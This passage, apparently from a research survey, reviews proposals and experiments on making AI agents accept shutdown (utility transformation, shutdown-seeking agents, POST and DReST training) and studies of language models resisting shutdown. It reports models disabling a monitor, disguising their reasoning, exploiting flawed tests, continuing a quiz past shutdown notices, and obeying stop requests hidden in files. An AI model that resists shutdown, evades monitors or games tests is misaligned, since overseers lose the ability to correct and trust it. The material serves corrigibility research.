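Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive. It can first detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 6 by the direct route and 5 after the detour, the chance of a request is ½, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
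|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accept | 3 | 6.1 |
| Detour, refuse | 5 | 5 |
| Detour, accept | 5 | 5.1 |

The agent can refuse shutdown without penalty, so it has no reason to take the detour. The new reward makes accepting shutdown slightly better than refusing, so the agent takes the direct route and shuts down if someone asks.

This differs from a payment because the agent receives nothing for being off. Its reward arrives after it has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. V and M both lie in the future, which the agent gives no weight, so the difference between them can't motivate it. The design still depends on V, though, because someone has to predict the long-run value of each action, and poor predictions will lead to poor choices.

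The method shares some weaknesses with indifference. The predictions assume that the agent will refuse, so the agent plans as though nobody will stop it. If disabling the switch helps with its work, the reward will favour disabling it, so Hudson advises making sure that disrupting the switch loses the agent at least a little reward. An extension penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, but designers need to know which actions would create such agents.

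Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In one, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision led to a correction. Large payments for accepting corrections worked about as well as the transformation overall. But agents that received these payments often ignored ripe fruit nearby and went after supervised unripe fruit to collect the payment. One would expect this behaviour when M is above V.

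In another experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson put the transformed goal in the prompt, that figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases, which is consistent with the design, since it leaves the original goal in place. The experiment shows that these models can follow such a goal when prompted with it. Hudson has yet to test whether training on the goal would make a language model adopt it.

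### Agents that want to be shut down

So far, designers have tried to keep M from exceeding V. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the reverse, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Negative rewards for staying on would have a similar effect. To make such an agent useful, its designers put obstacles between it and the off switch and remove them when it has done its work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe in exchange for the work.

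Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computer usage below some threshold, and reward the agent in training for pressing a button that shuts it down.

Rewarding shutdown also affects what an agent does after it succeeds. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain it has made them, so it may keep checking and making more. An agent that has shut down can't do anything further. An agent also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it has to be running to believe anything.

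Third, the goal acts as a tripwire. If the safe has a cryptographic lock and the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using its new ability against people.

The main objection is that such an agent would be either useless or dangerous. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes such agents as fairly safe but not very useful, because they shut down instead of working. Soares and colleagues fear that an agent unable to press its own button might do harm to get people to press it. Critics add that people want an off switch mainly to stop an agent that misbehaves, and misbehaving could be this agent's quickest way to get shut down.

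Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows only that the obstacles are hard to design. If an agent produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can shut it down and try again with a better environment. One improvement is to shut misbehaving agents down slowly, leaving them almost off, with too little computing power to cause more trouble.

Suppose, for example, that shutdown is worth 10 to the agent, its tasks take ten steps, and frightening people into pressing the button takes three. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, working is worth 3.5 and misbehaving 7.3, so the agent misbehaves. If a slow shutdown makes misbehaviour take 20 steps, misbehaving is worth only 1.2, and the agent works. At γ = 0.99, working is worth 9.0 and misbehaving with a slow shutdown is worth 8.2. This more patient agent would misbehave if it saw more than about a 10% chance that people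 would never let it stop after it finished its tasks, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would tolerate a 65% chance. The developer's reputation for keeping its word therefore matters more when the agent is patient.

The reply is reasonable for agents that can do only limited damage before someone stops them. It is much weaker if the first failure could be catastrophic, because designers may not get to try again. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process, then giving the deployed agents other goals. The deployed agents would be more useful but would no longer have the tripwire.

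A shutdown-seeking agent might also create successors that do not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because unsafe ones would pose the same risks to it that AI poses to people. But once the agent is off, nothing its successors do can affect its goal, so it would only need to make sure they didn't prevent its shutdown.

They accept that the agent may resist attempts to change its goal, so it is not fully corrigible. They also warn that training could produce a slightly different goal. An agent that cares about pressing the button rather than being off might disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. An agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible would have a reason to protect itself between shutdowns.

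### Staying on to collect rewards for stopping

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that programs learn from people's choices. People often approve of a step because of what it leads to, and a program can mistake this for approval of the step itself. If people want an agent to shut down, the program may therefore learn to reward steps towards shutdown, and the agent could then stay on to keep collecting that reward.

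Suppose an agent gets a one-time reward of 10 for being shut down and 0.2 for every step it spends beside the off switch. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting there forever is worth 2, so the agent shuts down. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 20, so the agent stays on. A small error in the reward can therefore reverse the behaviour of a patient agent.

Marklund and colleagues do not prove or test the claim about shutdown. Their theorems concern an example with three states, where reaching the goal sends the agent back to a long wait. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, an agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns about 0.2 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 1 per step for the stage just before the goal, the agent earns more learned reward by staying there, although the true reward for that stage is −1.

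There is also evidence from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key that would complete the level and end the game. Its learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which policies an agent prefers. Their method gives each state a score and rewards the agent with the discount factor γ times the new state's score, minus the old state's score. Suppose γ = 0.9 and standing beside the off switch has a score of 2. An agent that moves there from a state with a score of 0 gets 1.8, then loses 0.2 for every step it waits. If it waits forever, the discounted losses add up to 1.8 and cancel the initial reward. Designers can use this method when they write the rewards for progress themselves, but if a program learns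 the reward from people's choices, the designers may not know which part of it is for progress.

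## Training agents not to compare long and short runs

Most of the designs so far try to change whether the agent prefers stopping or continuing, by changing V, M or the agent's beliefs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that never compare the two.

### The theorem and a way around it

The proposal is a response to Thornley's First Theorem from 2024, by which an agent that prefers what it expects without a button press will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thorstad sets out the six conditions under which this holds:

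- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better;
- it doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them;
- it cares about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

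The theorem does not apply if the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's Second Theorem implies that ordinary indifference is too rare to help, but it assumes complete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents to have a kind of incomplete preferences called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

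"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run in which it collects 2 coins and a long run in which it collects 6. If it is indifferent between them, adding a third coin to the short run makes it always choose that run. A POST agent continues to choose at random, whether the short run has 3 coins or 300. When two runs are equally long, it always takes 3 coins over 2. Thornley compares this to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so when the mint has chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint.

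Unlike utility indifference, POST therefore leaves designers with no payment to keep in balance with V.

A known weakness of incomplete preferences is that an agent can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. An agent with a long run worth 6 coins might swap it for a short run, then swap that for a long run worth 5, because it has no preference against either swap. A clever agent might complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, which would prevent the loss without changing its preferences.

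### When actions only change the odds

POST covers choices between runs whose lengths the agent knows. Outside a simple test environment, an agent can usually only change the odds of stopping at a given time. One might therefore worry that a POST agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference among run lengths would not give up anything to resist shutdown. A competent agent never gives any run length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind. The same lengths are therefore possible whether or not it resists, and only their probabilities differ. The agent has no reason to give up anything to change those probabilities. Thornley compares this to a shop that picks your ice cream flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller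 to bias the wheel.

The resulting condition is called Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible run length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
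| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because for any given run length it makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting.

Neutrality gives no answer when an action helps in long runs and hurts in short ones, as most investments do. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For any two options X and Y that allow the same finite set of run lengths, the agent chooses X if

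Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l).

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. The formula is expected utility without the probabilities of the lengths. Suppose one action earns 1 dollar immediately, and another earns nothing immediately but 3 dollars if the agent is still running a step later. Adding the earnings from the short and long runs gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first action and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

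Adding utilities across runs of different lengths makes sense only if those utilities share a scale. Designers can set that scale by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles, which in effect gives each run length a fixed weight. The agent then acts like someone certain that nothing they do can affect how long they will live.

Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting shutdown if resistance doesn't set back the agent's goals at any run length. Thornley argues that resistance nearly always takes time or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. An exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off switch because that is the best site. Several independent ways to shut the agent down would guard against such accidents. Agents that create other agents are harder to deal with, since POST doesn't guarantee that the new ones will also be neutral.

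### A reward for varying the length of runs

To train agents this way, Thornley and co-workers use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same environment many times in a row, without being able to remember earlier rounds. Each round is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for collecting a coin of value c in mini-episode i as

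r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

In this formula, a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the safe arm's payoff in earlier sections. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run count equally. The power of λ lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen more often than its share.

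Two scores measure the result. For a policy π, with L the length of the run and C the coins collected (discounted by γ),

Usefulness(π) = Σₗ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

Neutrality(π) = −Σₗ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l).

Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. The Neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. A high score is evidence of POST, and getting from POST to the condition called Neutrality takes a further step.

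Thorstad discusses a gridworld in which a button extends the run from 2 steps to 5. A single row of cells can illustrate the scoring, with the button one step to the agent's left, a coin worth 2 one step to its right, and a coin worth 4 three steps to its right. In two steps the agent can reach only the nearer coin. If it presses the button first, it has four steps left, exactly enough to collect both coins.

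| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality score | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press, take the near coin | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always press, take both coins | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Press half the time, take all coins in reach | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Press half the time, take only the near coin | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary reward favours the second policy, while DReST favours the third. With λ at 0.9 and two mini-episodes, an agent that always presses earns 1 and then 0.949, for a total of 1.949. An agent that presses with probability one half also earns 1 in the first mini-episode, then 0.949 if it repeats its choice or 1.054 if it doesn't, for an average total of 2.001. The difference grows with the number of mini-episodes, and over 32 of them the totals are 15.9 and 32.7. Alternating would earn even more than choosing at random, but an agent can't do it without remembering its previous choice.

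*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proves that any policy maximising this reward over more than one mini-episode has the highest possible Usefulness and Neutrality scores.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley, Roman and their co-workers first tested DReST on simple agents that store a separate policy for each situation instead of using a neural network. In the main gridworld, a run lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent presses the button. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 mini-episodes. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary agents. A Neutrality score of 0.20 corresponds to choosing the long run about 97% of the time.

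In more realistic tasks, designers won't know m exactly, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in another experiment and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so agents chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. They consider this random enough, because the argument from POST to Neutrality doesn't need an even split.

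Cullen's team moved on to neural networks, which they trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained the agents on 976 gridworlds of up to 5 by 5 cells and tested them on 200 others the agents had not seen. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Usefulness in training gridworlds | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality score in new gridworlds |
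|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents in new gridworlds, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that acting at random keeps agents from memorising the training gridworlds, but they haven't tested this. The repetition that DReST requires didn't slow learning much. The DReST agents overtook the ordinary ones in new gridworlds within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps.

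DReST also works with training methods that are incompatible with safe interruptibility. Thornley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent trained with a method related to Q-learning allowed interruptions, while one trained with A2C learned to resist them.

### Experiments with language models

In April 2026, Cullen and her co-authors reported a Neutrality score of 0.97 for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces those results with experiments on four larger models, which reason before answering and are given the options in random order.

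The training prompts describe a task, such as analysing a dataset, whose result will be scored from 0 to 10. The model chooses when it will be shut down and whether to deliver stronger or weaker work. DReST rewards it for delivering the stronger work and for varying the shutdown time across 32 answers to the same prompt. On 500 prompts from six unfamiliar kinds of task, all four models almost always chose the stronger work, and their choice of shutdown time became much more random.

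Another 500 prompts tested whether this randomness leads to Neutrality. In one, the model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with a score of 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but this takes time and lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would not write the script, since it lowers the score at either shutdown time. In 300 similar prompts, the expected gain was small, typically about 0.4 points.

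| Model | Neutrality score | Answers that pay to delay shutdown | The same, when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

(In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for training with an ordinary reward and the figure after it is for DReST.)

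Two results suggest that DReST did more than make answers noisier. Noise alone would push the rates towards 50% but not below, and Qwen3-14B's rate fell to 45%. The DReST models also still changed the shutdown odds in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work at a given shutdown time. Raising the randomness of a Qwen3-14B without DReST training hardly changed how often the model paid to delay shutdown, but it never became as random as the DReST version, so this comparison doesn't rule out noise as the explanation.

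A fully neutral model would never pay to delay shutdown, but these models still do so in at least two-thirds of answers to the main test. This fits poorly with the theory. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent wouldn't choose at random between two lengths and then pay to change their odds, because that is like flipping a coin to decide and then paying to bias it. Yet gpt-oss-20b has a Neutrality score of 0.88, close to the 0.90 that a perfectly random chooser would average on this test, and it still pays in 75% of answers. More capable models may be more consistent, or developers may need to train for Neutrality directly.

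The models also answered multiple-choice questions about an imagined shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves tests on agents that use computers and websites for future work.

### The cost of not wanting more time

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often worth having. If the far coin in the small gridworld is worth 1,000 instead of 4, an ordinary agent collects coins worth 1,002. A DReST agent still presses the button only half the time, so it averages 502, yet it gets a perfect Usefulness score. The loss has no upper limit, because the far coin can be worth any amount. With more run lengths to choose from, the agent could also lose a larger share of what was available.

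Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either be jailed for not paying taxes or stay free, and that they are better off keeping the money either way. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agent likewise does its best for each run length but ignores its own influence on the length.

The objection also applies in deployment, where actions only shift the odds of different run lengths, even if neutral agents choose at random between known lengths only in training. In the scripting example, suppose the work is worth 1,000 if shutdown comes late, or 998 if the agent has also written the script. Writing the script would raise the expected score from about 352 to 749, but a neutral agent would still decline to write it.

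Cullen and her co-authors acknowledge that their Usefulness score doesn't match the everyday meaning of the word. They don't score agents by total coins because the best agent would then always prefer the longer run, and such agents might resist shutdown. They rely on Thornley's argument that Neutrality+ agents can still invest and plan, which they intend to test.

Thornley gives an example in which a neutral agent gives up most of its expected earnings. The agent can earn 1 dollar honestly, with a 1% risk of shutdown, or steal 2 dollars, with a 99% risk. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another 100 dollars. Honest work earns 100 dollars on average and theft earns 3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing gets it one more dollar whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down without a struggle and retrain it to dislike stealing. This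 reply is reasonable when the harm is small enough to put right afterwards.

How much this training reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what counts as a longer run. Thornley defines length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so a neutral robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic to avoid being run over. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that companies also train agents on other ways of affecting run length, such as asking for more time. An agent trained this way might not ask for an extra hour that its user would gladly give.

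Whether POST is worth this drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks advocates have yet to establish that. Cullen and her colleagues present POST as a safeguard in case an agent's other goals turn out badly. They expect it to be easier to instil than good goals, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward, but this too is untested.

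### Exploring without trying to last longer

Exploration seems especially vulnerable to this cost, because its benefits come later. None of these papers discusses bandit problems, so what follows is inference.

In a version of the earlier example, an agent can try the untried success-or-failure task or use a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.55 per step, and shutdown comes after either one step or three. In a one-step run, trying the task has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.05 less than the safe arm. In a three-step run, trying it first has an expected total reward of 1.725, which is 0.075 more than three safe steps. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore tries the task only if the chance of a long run is above 40%. A Neutrality+ agent that gives the two lengths equal weight always tries it, even if the true chance of a long run is 1%.

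A neutral agent still explores, but how much depends on the weights its designers gave to different run lengths, not on the real risk of shutdown. If each run length has nine-tenths the weight of the length one step shorter, and there is no other discounting, the agent's index for the untried task is 0.703, the same as with γ at 0.9. A real risk of shutdown lowers an ordinary agent's index but not this one's, so the neutral agent might keep exploring for the sake of steps it will probably never get. If the weights favoured short runs, it would explore too little even when it was safe from interruption.

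A neutral agent does not try to secure the time it needs to benefit from exploration. Suppose the chance of the three-step run is 10% and the agent can raise it to 90%. An ordinary agent would give up as much as 0.94 to do this and would then explore instead of taking the safe arm, while a neutral agent would give up nothing. People would therefore have to grant the extra time for research that is worthwhile only in a longer run.

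Good news does not make a neutral agent harder to stop. An ordinary agent requires a larger reward to retire after a success, but a neutral agent would give up nothing for more time, either before or after the success.

Thornley concedes an exception, which is that neutral agents can gain by committing themselves, before the news arrives, to resist shutdown if things go well or to seek it if they go badly. This makes long runs look better, because more of them follow good news. Such a commitment resembles the mechanical arm that pressed the button after an unlucky coin toss. In the bandit example, the agent could arrange for its run to last three steps after a success and end at once after a failure. The value of a long run would rise from 1.725 to 2.35, and that of a short run would fall from 0.5 to 0. The sum would rise by 0.125, so the agent would make the arrangement unless doing so reduced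 the reward in each run by more than about 0.06.

Thornley expects the drawbacks of such commitments to deter most agents, and here small drawbacks are enough. But the gain from committing grows with the stakes, and an agent whose task is to explore is always about to learn something new.

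## Language-model agents told to stop in the middle of a task

In the DReST experiments, language models answered questions about imagined shutdowns, and in most answers to the main test they still gave something up for more time. Other researchers give models a task to carry out. Some measure whether the model stops when further work is no longer worthwhile, which corresponds to retirement. Others tell the model to stop while it still has work to do, which corresponds to shutdown.

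### Knowing when to stop

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 2,200 simulated jobs, such as restocking a warehouse or planning delivery routes. Each job was based on a mathematical problem that the researchers had already solved by computer, so they could compare the model's result with the computed solution.

They also tested the model on two kinds of stopping problem not used in training. In the first, the agent can inspect any option for a fee and finally claims one, as in the box example. In the second, options appear one at a time, and the agent must take the latest or give it up for good.

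One inspection task had 14 candidates. In its first two inspections, the untrained model found the candidate it would eventually choose, worth 93.29. It then inspected all the others, paid 134 in total and ended with −40.71. The trained model chose the same candidate but stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and ended with 66.29. Its reasoning, which used the same comparison as an index, was that more inspections would be worthwhile only if they turned up something dramatically better, which seemed unlikely.

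The average results are less impressive. Shen and colleagues score a simple default policy as 0 and the best choice in hindsight as 1.

| Task | Default policy | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to inspect, then claim one option | Inspect everything | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Take the latest option or lose it | Take the first option | 0.35 | 0.77 |

In the inspection tasks, training usually helped much less than it did with the 14 candidates. The scores come from one training run and 100 tasks of each kind. They also understate how well both models did, because no agent has hindsight. With two options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the best rule is to take the first if it is worth more than ½. This rule yields 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first and 0.667 for someone who can see both before choosing. The best rule therefore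 closes only three quarters of the gap between always taking the first and choosing with hindsight.

The untrained model seems to have more trouble acting than calculating. On five other kinds of problem, it scored 0.96 when given the whole problem in writing, but 0.20 when it had to work through the same kind of problem step by step in a simulated job, or 0.23 if it knew all the hidden numbers from the start. Training raised the step-by-step score from 0.20 to 0.82. Shen and colleagues did not try written versions of the two stopping problems, but a model could plausibly solve the Bellman equation in a written problem and still inspect all 14 candidates when it has to act. The untrained model can also explore too little. In a budgeting task, it looked at four of the eight items, began spending, and had too little left when a valuable item reached its peak.

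Stopping theory may therefore describe a well-trained agent better than an untrained one. But an agent that has learned to stop when stopping benefits it isn't necessarily easier for people to stop, because it still has a reason to continue whenever V is above M. Shen and colleagues did not test how their trained model responds to a shutdown request.

### A shutdown during a maths quiz

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models resist being shut down in the middle of a task in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve in sequence. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3,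 GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In a stopping model, the remaining problems make V positive and being off is worth nothing, so an agent that cares only about the quiz should resist shutdown.

Clearer instructions had very different effects on the three models. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

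Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, had examined an earlier version of the experiment. They read the reasoning Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. Grok 4 was not among these three models, so this doesn't contradict Schlatter's results.

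Rajamanoharan and Nanda also asked models to shut down only after completing the task, and the models always complied. An optimal-stopping model predicts this, since an agent gains nothing by continuing after the quiz is finished. But the simpler idea that models follow instructions when the instructions don't conflict predicts it too.

Gemini's reasoning also often included the idea that the situation might be a puzzle, with getting past the shutdown notice as the real test. In the comments below the post, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice warns players that taking the key will end the game early.

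A critic in the same discussion argues that it doesn't matter whether the instructions were unclear, because the model's reasoning, that shutdown would stop it from completing its task, applies to almost any goal. The critic adds that developers can write instructions only for the cases they anticipate. The reply is that a goal from a prompt differs from one that a model carries between conversations, because people can overrule a prompted goal by adding a sentence to the prompt.

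Both sides describe an agent with V above M, but they disagree about how easily people can change that. The quiz shows that an unfinished task is enough to make some models resist, though a clear instruction usually outweighs it. The quiz gives no information about goals models acquired in training.

Thorstad adds that the experiment covers a single harmless task and that the resistance comes largely from Grok 4. The second point is fair when the prompt asked models to comply, but without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

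### Interrupting recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to shutdown requests during ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents doing a task, cut each one at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked the model under test to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. The researchers did not carry out any further work the model proposed.

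The recordings came from three datasets: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains real sessions between developers and coding assistants. Biyani and colleagues took 50 recordings from each and combined them with six kinds of request, ten interruption points and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model failed to comply if it postponed, refused or went on working.

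| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

An agent that cared only about finishing would almost never stop with work left to do. These language models stopped in 90% to 97% of tests, so the request must strongly influence their decision. An optimal stopping model can represent this by including a payoff for obeying in M, which leaves only the few cases in which a language model carried on to be explained.

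The remaining replies, some of them empty or in the wrong format, neither stopped nor continued the task. They made up 2.4% of replies on SWE-bench, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench and 1.9% on SWE-chat, and Biyani and colleagues count them as neither compliance nor non-compliance. They matter most for DeepSeek, which gave such replies in 20% of its Terminal-Bench tests and stopped in only 72%. A developer who needs the agent to stop would have to count them as failures too.

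Non-compliance also varied with the reason given for the shutdown. One of the six requests was a notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This lowers V directly, and it produced the least non-compliance in all three datasets, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) left the value of the work unchanged. It produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, at 1.5%, and the rate on Terminal-Bench was 4.4%.

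This pattern fits a stopping model, but the requests also differed in wording and apparent sender. In other tests, where agents could not verify a request, they resisted an order from a human overseer less than they resisted a cancellation. The sender's authority may therefore matter as much as what the agent stands to lose.

Models may also behave differently when they judge that they are probably being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. These judges gave SWE-chat recordings an average score of 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it included. They scored the other two datasets above 0.9 even without the request. A sudden order to stop can make real work look like a test to these judges, though the agents under test may have judged it differently.

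### Is the request genuine?

A "stop" message might come from the operator, or from a stranger who hid it in a file the agent reads. Biyani and colleagues first ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, so agents could not tell who sent the message. Non-compliance reached 47.5% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, compared with 11.7% when it could verify the sender.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. In the tests without verification, the researchers counted every reply in which the model did not stop as non-compliant, including those in which it ignored the request. The next table uses one measure for both, the share of replies in which the model did not stop.

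| Model | SWE-bench, can verify | SWE-bench, cannot verify | Terminal-Bench, can verify | Terminal-Bench, cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
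| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| All models | 3.2% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 17.3% |

On this measure, verification roughly halves the failures, a smaller improvement than in the headline rates. DeepSeek got much worse on Terminal-Bench, mostly because it gave many replies there that did nothing.

Agents with no way to verify shutdown requests also obeyed unauthorized ones. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The correct response was to continue the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. The models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests also stopped most often for fake ones.

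Thorstad's argument that a request is evidence of danger helps explain why verification matters. An agent learns little from a request that anyone could have written, so it has less reason to lower its estimate of V. Models seldom resisted after checking the signature. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of cases after a successful check and in 28.7% of all other cases. But models chose whether to check, and a model already inclined to stop may be more likely to check.

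Verification did not eliminate resistance. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had confirmed the request was genuine. Kimi, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

### The reasons agents give

Another AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
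|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

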